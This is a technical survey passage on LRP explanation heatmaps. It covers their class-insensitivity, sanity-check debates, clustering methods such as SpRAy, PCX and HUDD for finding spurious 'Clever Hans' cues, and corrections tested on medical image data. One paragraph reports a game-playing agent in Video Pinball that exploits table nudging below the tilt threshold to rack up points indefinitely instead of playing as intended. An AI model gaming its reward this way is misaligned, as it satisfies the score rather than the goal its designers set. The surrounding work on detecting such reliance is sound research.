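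Apart from the basic rule, DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward pass that did not converge. It explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference image, such as a blurred copy. Like the alpha-beta rule, it separates positive and negative contributions, but at each layer negative weights can turn negative relevance from the layer above into positive relevance, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

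They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed the problem. There was no correct heatmap for comparison, so users could blame the network for a strange explanation. Most standard test images also show only one kind of object, and a heatmap that marks it looks right for the correct class. And some applications may lose little if the heatmap ignores the later layers. In brain scans, for example, small local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and the images contain no conflicting evidence. The problem would also be easy to overlook in a gaze network, since all eight of its classes concern the same eye, but a class-insensitive heatmap of the pixels cannot help an engineer understand why the network predicted TopLeft instead of TopCenter. Heatmaps of hidden layers near the output lose less class sensitivity, which matters for HUDD because it clusters internal heatmaps made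 with the z-plus rule.

### What composite rules recover

Sixt and colleagues also tested composite rules that use the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule, with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three dense layers, relevance began to converge only when it reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the weights did change the heatmaps, but mainly by making some regions stronger and others weaker. The details within each region stayed much the same.

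This fits the photograph of a cat and a dog that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used. A composite rule could separate the animals because they stood in different places, but it could not reliably show which of the dog's features distinguished its breed from others.

The lower layers can also hide evidence against a class. In the two-neuron example, suppose the basic rule assigns relevances of 3 and −1 in an upper layer. After four layers of the z-plus rule, the relevances are 1.16 and 0.84, which still add up to 2 but no longer include a negative value.

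Composite rules helped less on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that they did not prevent convergence across the whole heatmap. The network has only one dense layer, which follows a step that averages each filter's activations over the whole image. In the backward pass, this step passes the same gradient to every position. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance from all over the image.

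### Explaining one class against another

Other researchers tried to restore the difference between classes by subtraction. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) had already reported that LRP heatmaps hardly depended on the class. It applied the zᴮ rule at the pixels and the z-plus rule in the layers above, on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image, the heatmaps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a single heatmap for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for both classes highlighted both animals.

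Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of heatmaps across classes to the pattern of active neurons and the positions chosen by max-pooling, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues rejected this explanation. The basic rule is good evidence against the explanation, because the rule sends relevance through the same active neurons and pooling positions, yet its heatmaps do change with the class.

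The remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, contrastive LRP, computes one heatmap R for the chosen class and another, R_dual, for its opposite. It keeps only what the first has in excess:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual).

They built the opposite of "zebra" in two ways. One version spreads the zebra score evenly over all other classes and propagates it back through the network from there. The other reverses the sign of the zebra neuron's weights. In pictures containing both a zebra and an elephant, both versions mainly highlighted the animal whose class was being explained.

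To measure the benefit, they covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant point of each ImageNet validation image and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

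Contrastive LRP improved on LRP in both networks, but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did better still. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test, so its better score here is a reason to be cautious about the measure. When an image shows only one object, a heatmap can locate the most relevant point to cover without distinguishing between classes.

Gu and colleagues also compared heatmaps for eight neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer, using a picture of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave almost the same heatmap for all eight. The contrastive version linked one neuron mainly to a toy lion, another to a gorilla and a third to a monkey. When the researchers covered the patch linked to a neuron, that neuron's activation usually fell the most, which supports the contrastive heatmaps. Similar classes were still hard to separate, a problem Gu and colleagues left to future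 work.

Spreading the penalty evenly has a drawback that Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to correct. A class that is nowhere in the picture counts as much against the zebra as the elephant standing beside it. Iwana and colleagues instead start from the derivatives of the chosen class's softmax probability. If p_t is the probability of the chosen class and p_n that of another class, the starting relevances are

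p_t(1 − p_t) for the chosen class and −p_t p_n for each other class.

With probabilities of 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for elephant and 0.1 for a third class, the relevance values at the output are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the elephant now receives three times the penalty of the third class. On VGG-16, the method removed almost all of the spider from the heatmap for "spider web". It did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or when the chosen class was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, because the rival classes outweighed the chosen one.

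With subtraction, the heatmap explains why a class scores higher than competing classes, rather than why its score is high. This is often more useful for a misclassified image. But the starting relevances add up to zero, so the heatmap no longer divides the class score among the pixels.

Subtraction does not stop the convergence either, as Sixt and colleagues point out. In the two-neuron example, a starting relevance of (1, −1) shrinks to (0.0081, −0.0081) after four layers. Scaling it up for display makes it look as strong as any other heatmap, although less than 1 per cent of the starting relevance remains. In larger networks, if the same matrix applies at each layer, the differences between classes usually become similar too. A contrastive heatmap can therefore separate a zebra from an elephant and still show little about finer distinctions.

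### A reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues defended methods that do badly in the randomisation test. Several of them were inventors of LRP. They began by noting that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants change little under randomisation, yet beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that remove pixels in order of relevance.

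The removal test covered 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. It replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each image with patches from a blurred copy and measured how much the prediction fell. Blurred patches create fewer artificial edges than random colours do.

One reason for the conflict is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two heatmap patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

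(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With both variances at 1 and C₂ at 0.01, the factor is then about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would thus pass with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from this. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared differences, so a different measure of similarity would not solve the problem.

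They also argue that a good heatmap should keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and a feature they do not respond to cannot affect the output, whatever the weights above. In one experiment, they randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, and a lake and a lawn that had been irrelevant remained so. They computed these heatmaps with a composite rule, using the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the dense ones.

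Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as another group of equal size, and the weights above them are random with an average of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it. If the weak group has a hundred times as many neurons, the limit rises to 25 per cent. Binder and colleagues estimated these chances from the activations of trained networks and found them low.

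In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. LRP attributed most of the score to the skip connection, and the part of the heatmap that came through it barely changed. A complete change in the heatmap would have been wrong, because the network's output was still partly the same.

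Two other papers support this caution. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used constructed pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on these tasks, so its earlier failure may have depended partly on the choice of images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradient unmodified do respond to random weights, as Sixt and colleagues' theory predicts.

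Binder and colleagues conclude that one should use the randomisation test only to check whether a heatmap changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their arguments justify this, since a low similarity score can come from noise and a fairly high one can be correct.

But they do not answer the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. The reply cites their paper once, as a case of authors who advise discarding methods that fail, and does not discuss the rank-one theorem. It also leaves out the comparison of heatmaps for different classes, which uses a trained network with all its weights intact. Heatmaps for a cat and a dog should not be almost identical, though some similarity is reasonable here too, since a blank patch of sky is irrelevant to every class. The objection about noise does not apply to the measurement with random relevance vectors, because that measurement does not use SSIM.

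Passing the removal test does not show that the z-plus rule's heatmaps are specific to a class either. If a photograph shows only one object, a heatmap can mark that object for every class, and removing the marked pixels will still lower the prediction. Both results can therefore be right. LRP can find the parts of an image that matter to the network without showing which class they support.

### Bounds on averaged relevance

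Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, used the same matrix description to study heatmaps averaged over many altered copies of an image, for example with different brightness or added noise. They wanted to know how many copies make the average stable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, answers this when a pixel's relevance always stays within a range of known width w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than t if the number of copies is

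m = w² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

If the starting relevance is 1, w is also 1 for the z-plus rule, since no pixel can receive less than nothing or more than the total. For the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, in a network of n layers,

w = 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹.

Neither width depends on the size of the weights, because multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by ten leaves the shares unchanged. The corresponding width for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues obtained a similar bound that holds only if γ is large enough to limit negative contributions.

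The guarantees are too loose for an engineer to use in choosing the number of copies. With β = 1 and 16 layers, w is about 3.2 billion. The z-plus rule needs only 185 copies to keep the error below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, but an error of 0.1 would be far larger than the average pixel's share of the relevance, which is about 0.00002 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Binder and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each image and compared each average with one from a separate set of copies. Without scaling, the typical distance between the two averages was about 70 to 78,000 times as large for the gradient as for the z-plus rule or the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. Much of this gap arises because the methods produce numbers of different sizes. After they scaled the averages to equal length, the gradient's distance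 was 2.1 to 5.1 times that of the z-plus rule and 0.9 to 2.2 times that of the alpha-beta rule. The gamma rule was less stable than the gradient on the one transformer they tested.

The 2025 paper also uses the independence from weight size to explain LRP's low sensitivity to randomised weights, but the bounds alone do not show this. The heatmaps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both stay within the range from 0 to 1, yet they mark opposite pixels. A bound limits how large a pixel's relevance can be, while class-insensitivity concerns how relevance is distributed, which the rank-one theorem addresses. Some of the stability may even result from convergence, because a heatmap that the later layers cannot alter has fewer ways to vary. An engineer with a stable average can check for this by comparing it with the average for another class.

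## 2019 to 2025: comparing many heatmaps to find what a network wrongly relies on

An engineer can learn little from one heatmap with a bright patch in the corner, because the patch may be an accident of that image. If the same patch appears in a fifth of the heatmaps for a class, the network has probably learned to use it. Researchers began using programs to sort thousands of heatmaps and find such patterns. The heatmaps being compared usually all explain the same class, so it matters less that LRP heatmaps for different classes can look alike. But LRP may still mark something that does not favour the class, so researchers need to change the recurring patch in the image and see how the prediction responds before concluding that the network relies on it.

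### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other summarised how the small regions of an image differ from typical ones, using Fisher vectors, a successor to the bag-of-words method. Both recognised horses very accurately on the test set.

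In the LRP heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and pictures of other things rarely did. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection.

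Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's, so damage from the editing is unlikely to explain the drop. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than the heatmap, which only indicated where to cut.

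They named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a 1907 investigation found it was reading its questioner's body language.

### Agents that play video games

The same paper applied LRP to neural networks that play Atari games. Each network receives the last four frames of the game and estimates the long-term reward of every possible action. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the z-plus rule to explain the estimate for the best action, except in the lowest layer, where they used the w² rule because the black background would otherwise receive no relevance.

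In Video Pinball, the agent did not use the flippers but still scored better than people. It nudged the table to steer the ball through a pipe four times, which earned an extra ball, and then bounced it back and forth over another scoring switch indefinitely. It nudged gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty, though a real machine would probably have stopped play. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, which prompted the researchers to look at the games more closely. The nudging is visible in the play itself, but the claim that the network ignores the flippers depends on the heatmaps.

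The researchers also measured how the heatmaps changed during training on Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saved 200 versions of the network in each of six training runs and showed all of them the same frames. For each object, they divided its share of the relevance by its share of the frame's area, much as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did with object boxes. The ball became prominent first, and the paddle a few rounds of training later. After about 40 rounds, relevance began to shift to the edges of the wall, where good players dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce above the bricks. Relevance never shifted this way in a smaller network with only one dense layer, which also played worse than people. Gradient maps did not mark the tunnel.

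### How SpRAy sorts heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. Their Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates much of the search. It first computes LRP heatmaps for all images of one class and shrinks them to a common, small size, which speeds up the comparison but discards fine detail. It then builds a graph that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.

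The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. If A contains the strengths of the links and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total link strength, the matrix is

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2).

If the graph has k unconnected pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. In real data, a few weak links usually connect the pieces, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The analyst therefore sorts the eigenvalues by size and looks for the first large jump, known as the eigengap.

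| Links | Eigenvalues | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus a link of strength 0.1 between 2 and 3 | 0, 0.09, 1.91, 2 | 2 |
| Every heatmap equally with every other | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1 |

The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give each heatmap a set of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm uses to group the heatmaps. A person then inspects each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

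SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. Heatmaps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

SpRAy also found a fault that the researchers had missed when inspecting the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the padding mattered. This is stronger evidence of SpRAy's usefulness than the horse tag, since nobody had suspected the padding.

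### Cues that SpRAy can miss

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. In a heatmap shrunk to four cells, a tag in the first cell gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and the same tag in the last cell gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so the two heatmaps don't overlap. This may be why the horse tag formed two groups. A cue that appears in a different place in each image may form no group, and a change in brightness has no particular location to compare.

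Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on handwritten digits with a cue they had planted. They trained one network for each of the ten digits, giving a fifth of that digit's training images a distinctive colour. They then coloured all the validation images. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from at least 98 per cent to below 30 per cent, and SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white images. SpRAy missed the cue for 8, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

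To search all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Anders and colleagues ranked them by a score that compares how far apart a class's groups of heatmaps lie with the spread within each group. They checked the ranking by looking for suspicious cues by hand. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, the score predicted well which classes contained such a cue. Among the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random, it did little better than chance, so a low score does not show that a class is free of such cues.

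SpRAy was also applied to relevance in hidden layers, where a neuron's response depends less on the exact position of a feature. In the class "swimming trunks", the groups separated best at a middle layer. The two most distinct of the 32 groups there contained good pictures of trunks. The third most distinct group contained pictures of bare male torsos, which should not count as evidence of trunks. An engineer who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed the torsos. HUDD also compares relevance in hidden layers.

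Comparing activations instead of relevance does not always reveal such cues. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and applied an existing test for outliers among the hidden activations. The test did no better than chance at finding the altered pictures. They did not report a SpRAy result for the same pictures, so the experiment does not show that relevance would have done better.

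### Removing a cue from the network

Once engineers have found a cue in a group of images, they can try to make the network ignore it. Anders and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. The first, A-ClArC, adds the cue to images of other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer indicates any one class. In the experiment with coloured digits, some of the original networks had only 10 per cent accuracy when every digit was coloured. After retraining, all of them classified the coloured digits nearly as accurately as ordinary test images.

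On ImageNet, the results depended on the cue. Adding a jigsaw-piece pattern to every validation image made accuracy collapse, and retraining raised it again to about 50 per cent. Adding a watermark to every image hardly affected accuracy, with or without A-ClArC, even though the heatmaps for "garbage truck" had marked the watermark just as clearly. A cue can therefore have high relevance in one class without being able to override the evidence for another.

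P-ClArC, the second method, needs no retraining of the network. It trains a simple linear classifier to tell the hidden activations of images with the cue from those without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that represents the cue. If z is the average activation of clean images, the method replaces an image's activations a with

a′ = a − (vᵀa − vᵀz) · v.

Suppose a = (4, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and the clean average along v is 1. The image's value along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is 3 above the clean average. Subtracting 3v gives (2.2, −0.4), whose value along v is 1, and changes nothing at right angles to v. If the network also represents useful information partly along v, the method removes some of that too.

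Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a classifier of skin lesions trained on the public ISIC 2019 dataset. Some of its photographs show colourful plasters, but only next to ordinary moles, so a network could learn that a plaster means a harmless lesion. When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations at a deep layer, the average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. P-ClArC reversed most of this change, but this is weak evidence that it works, because it subtracts the same direction the researchers had just added. They also showed heatmaps for real photographs of plasters, in which P-ClArC reduced the relevance on the plaster and increased it on the mole.

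The method worked less well on a classifier that relied on shirt collars to tell men's faces from women's, and overall accuracy fell. Anders and colleagues had learned the collar direction from pictures of men, and in one picture of a woman the method treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

### Splitting relevance by concept

A pixel heatmap shows where the relevance lies but not which feature the network detected there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues separate the features in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022, journal version 2023). They run an ordinary LRP pass as far as a hidden layer, keep the relevance of one chosen filter, set the rest to zero, and continue down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows that filter's part in the decision.

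In the hand-worked network, the basic rule assigns the two inputs relevances of 2 and 4 when we keep only the first hidden neuron's relevance, and −2 and 1 when we keep only the second's. The separate heatmaps therefore show the first input's two opposing effects, which cancel in the ordinary heatmap.

One can find out what a filter detects by looking at the images in which it received the most relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each filter represents one concept, but in practice several filters can respond to the same thing, and one filter can respond to several unrelated things.

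A program can also group explanations by concept relevances instead of pixels. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). It describes each prediction by the relevance of every filter in a layer, then fits a small number of overlapping clusters to the predictions for one class. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which the paper defines as a "prediction strategy".

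Suppose a horse classifier has filters for the animal, the rider and lettering. One prototype might have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these filters, and another 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A new picture with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85 is close to the second prototype, so an engineer can see that the lettering was decisive. A picture with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 is close to neither and is worth checking, although an unusual prediction can still be correct. However, if a network often uses a bad cue, the cue gets its own prototype and predictions based on it look normal, so somebody also has to check the prototypes.

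### Planted and real cues in medical data

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) combined these methods in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and tested them on four medical collections: 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some cues were already present, such as rulers beside melanomas and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The team planted others in a single class of each collection to measure how much a network relied on them.

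One experiment on melanoma images applied SpRAy to pixel heatmaps and to relevance after the third of the four blocks of a ResNet-50. At the hidden layer, it used only each filter's highest relevance anywhere in the image, which discards position. SpRAy found the black circles left by a microscope with both inputs, since these always surround the lesion. It found rulers only at the hidden layer, because the pixel heatmaps of images with rulers were scattered among all the others.

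The most common planted cue was a burst of constant signal in half the heart recordings of one disease. SpRAy grouped these recordings together, but they did not stand out as unusual. PCX gave them their own prototype, which covered 50 per cent of the test recordings for that disease. However, PCX failed to isolate a timestamp planted in images when it was applied to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The network's accuracy fell from 93 to 42 per cent when Pahde and colleagues added the timestamp to every test image, so it relied heavily on the timestamp.

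A group found in this way rarely contains every affected image. Pahde and colleagues therefore used the first examples to learn a direction for the cue, as P-ClArC does, and ranked all other images along it. At the best layer of a VGG-16, an X-ray with a pacemaker ranked above one without in 98 per cent of pairs, compared with 91 per cent using the best single filter in that layer. Some high-ranking images showed a ruler or pacemaker that the people labelling the data had missed. LRP can then locate the cue in each image, though not always completely; for the black circles, it marked only the border.

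The strongest evidence comes from tests that add a cue to every image. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on these tests before and after a correction called RR-ClArC, which trains the network further while penalizing its sensitivity to the cue's direction in its activations.

| Planted cue | Share of one class with the cue in training | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue in every image | The same, after correction |
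|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin lesions | 20% | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 10% | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 10% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

P-ClArC raised the last column's figures only to 0.59, 0.92 and 0.76, and it reduced accuracy on clean images. On a VGG-16 for skin lesions, clean accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.42. Applying the projection only to images that appeared to contain the cue avoided nearly all of this loss. RR-ClArC hardly helped in vision transformers, where accuracy on images with the timestamp stayed at 0.42. These tests used only planted cues, so they do not show how well the corrections work for real cues such as rulers or pacemakers.

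### Less relevance does not always mean less reliance

Pahde and colleagues also measured the share of LRP relevance on each planted cue, so the heatmaps can be compared with the effect of adding the cue. The relevance share and this effect often changed together, but not reliably.

In the ResNet-50 for digestive-tract images, 51 per cent of the relevance lay on the timestamp before correction. After RR-ClArC, the share was still 34 per cent, but adding the timestamp lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. P-ClArC reduced the share further, to 18 per cent, but the network made more errors on images with the timestamp, so the less effective correction would have looked better if judged by heatmaps alone.

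On the heart recordings, one correction penalised the network for sensitivity to the one second of each recording that contained the planted signal. The rate at which the signal caused false diagnoses fell from 43 to 32 per cent, but the share of relevance on that second rose from 48 to 57 per cent. An engineer with only the heatmaps would have concluded that the correction had made the network worse.

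## 2020: why LRP was chosen for safety analysis, and how its heatmaps are clustered

SpRAy and PCX group a network's predictions for one class, whether right or wrong, while a safety analysis starts from the wrong ones. The gaze network that Fahmy and colleagues studied with IEE misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 test images, and nobody had a list of the causes. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 recommended that engineers inspect such images by hand. At ten seconds per image, this would take about 15 hours for this network, and the engineer would have to notice what images seen hours apart have in common.

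Existing programs did not solve the problem. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* that some methods can learn to sort failures by cause, but only if somebody has already labelled examples of each cause. MODE, a debugging method from 2018, selects new images for retraining but does not separate the causes of error. It also has to modify and retrain the network repeatedly to make its selection.

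Fahmy and colleagues assumed that images that fail for the same reason produce similar heatmaps. A program could then group the failures without knowing their causes, and an engineer could look at a few images from each group to work out what they share. The program uses the heatmaps only for grouping, so the engineer never has to read one, which avoids many of the misunderstandings that Adebayo and colleagues observed.

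### The reasons for choosing LRP

HUDD needs relevance scores for hidden neurons, which ruled out black-box methods such as occlusion because they can score only pixels. Later work by Pahde and colleagues supports using scores from hidden layers. They found the rulers beside melanomas only when they grouped relevance from a hidden layer.

But another way to score hidden neurons is to multiply each one's activation by its derivative, which takes only an ordinary backward pass. In a ReLU network, this gives the same scores as LRP's basic rule. Fahmy and colleagues do not discuss this option, though it would have been easy to try on the gaze network, which follows AlexNet's design and has only five convolutional layers and three dense ones.

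HUDD's inventors rejected deconvolution and guided backpropagation because these produce sparse heatmaps that "do not fully explain the DNN result". LRP heatmaps were supposed to be precise and non-sparse. The evidence for this difference is weak. When Samek and colleagues saved heatmaps as JPEG files, those from LRP were smaller than those from deconvolution, the opposite of what one would expect if deconvolution's were sparser. Attaoui and colleagues, who include most of HUDD's inventors, later wrote that the neurons relevant to an error may be only a small proportion of a layer. An LRP heatmap can therefore be nearly empty too. Sparseness is also not necessarily a disadvantage in clustering, since two images with the same few relevant neurons are easy to match.

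A better reason to avoid the two methods was that their heatmaps barely depend on the class being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", and they say the same of deconvolution. But LRP's z-plus rule also has this weakness.

Other methods, such as contrastive LRP, propagate only the difference between classes. Fahmy and colleagues say that this "may compromise clustering", but they report no experiment. For an error, the difference could be the most useful part. If the network outputs TopLeft for an eye that is looking to the top centre, an engineer wants to know why it chose TopLeft over the correct class, which contrastive LRP aims to show.

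Deep Taylor decomposition was the accepted justification for LRP in 2020, but it permits so many rules that it gives little reason to prefer this particular one. Convenience was a stronger argument for LRP at the time, because its inventors had published working code and a tutorial. Fahmy and colleagues, who built on that code, also describe LRP as applicable to any network architecture.

Engineers have to adapt the LRP code to each network. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, describe a version of the tool that accepts only networks with LRP built in. They supply two, AlexNet for classification and KPNet for predicting numerical values, and say that engineers can easily extend others. But Attaoui and colleagues warn that the extension might be particularly complex, since the formula depends on the type of layer, and that companies often buy finished networks they cannot modify.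 Software libraries have reduced this work but not eliminated it. Zennit, for example, computes LRP for networks written in PyTorch, but according to its *Getting started* guide, every part of the network must be a PyTorch module, including the activation functions.

### What Grad-CAM lacks

Fahmy and colleagues give a further reason for their choice, which is that Grad-CAM "does not enable the generation of heatmaps for convolutional DNN layers". This is wrong as stated, because convolutional layers are exactly where Selvaraju and colleagues define the method. Let A^k be the activations of filter k at all positions of such a layer, and let y be the class score. Grad-CAM first averages the derivatives over the Z positions to give each filter a single weight:

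α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the weighted activations of all the filters and sets negative results to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Grad-CAM produces one value per position, so it doesn't give the separate score for each neuron that HUDD requires. In a layer with 169 positions and 256 filters, Grad-CAM produces 169 values and LRP produces 43,264.

Grad-CAM sums over filters, which discards information that clustering may need. Suppose a layer has two positions and two filters, one for eyelids and one for pupils, each with a weight of 1. In one image the eyelid filter responds with 4 on the left and the pupil filter with 4 on the right. In another image the positions are swapped. Grad-CAM gives the map (4, 4) for both. Keeping the four products of weight and activation separate gives (4, 0, 0, 4) for the first image and (0, 4, 4, 0) for the second, which distinguishes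 them. A small change to Grad-CAM's formula could thus have supplied one score per neuron, although it would no longer be the published method.

Grad-CAM has two other limitations that make it less suitable for HUDD, which compares results from all layers. Dense layers have no spatial positions, so a Grad-CAM map has no obvious meaning there. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that maps from the shallow layers of ResNets were much worse at distinguishing classes than maps from deep layers.

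### Measuring the distance between two failures

For a misclassified image, HUDD starts LRP from the score of the class that the network wrongly chose, so the heatmap explains the error.

One of the six networks in the study predicts the positions of 27 landmarks on a face instead of a class. Fahmy and colleagues count its output as wrong if the landmarks are off by more than four pixels on average. For each wrong output, they start LRP from the landmark with the largest error. They run the clustering separately for each of seven parts of the face, such as the nose or the left eyebrow, because errors on an eyebrow and errors on the mouth are unlikely to produce comparable heatmaps.

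LRP gives every failing image an internal heatmap for each layer. In the original version of the method, from early 2020, HUDD compared these relevance scores directly. Later versions first apply min-max scaling, which maps the scores in a layer to the range from 0 to 1:

H̃ = (H − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest relevance scores in the layer. Under the z-plus rule the smallest score is normally 0, so scaling amounts to dividing by the largest. The distance between images a and b at layer L is then the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps,

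D_L(a, b) = √( Σ_i Σ_j (H̃_a,ij − H̃_b,ij)² ),

where i runs over the rows of the matrix and j over its columns. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes the same procedure, in which HUDD builds a separate table of distances for every layer.

Attaoui and colleagues point out that when only a few neurons matter for an error, this distance also sums many near-zero differences, which together can outweigh the important ones. For example, if the 100 important neurons in a layer of 43,264 differ by 0.5 between two images and the rest differ by 0.03, the important neurons add 25 to the sum of squares and the rest add about 39. More than half of the sum then comes from neurons that have almost no bearing on the error.

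The comparison also depends on position. If an eyelid filter has high relevance at one position in the first image and at the neighbouring position in the second, HUDD treats the two as completely different. SpRAy has the same problem with pixels. The problem is smaller for the gaze network, because the software crops each picture to the eye, so the eyelid and pupil appear in roughly the same places. It does not arise in dense layers.

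Calculating the distances takes time because 5,371 failing images form 14.4 million pairs, and each comparison in a layer of that size involves 43,264 subtractions. Fahmy and colleagues report that generating and clustering the heatmaps took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network on a computing cluster. They suggest running this step overnight.

### Merging images into clusters

HUDD groups the images by hierarchical agglomerative clustering. Each image begins as a cluster of its own, and the program repeatedly merges two clusters until only one remains. To decide which two to merge, it uses Ward's method, which measures the spread of a cluster C by the error sum of squares. This is normally the sum of the squared distances from each image to the cluster's centre, but one can calculate it from the distances between pairs of images:

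SSE(C) = (1/|C|) · Σ D(a, b)²,

where |C| is the number of images in the cluster and the sum includes each pair once. At every step, the program makes the merger that increases the total SSE least.

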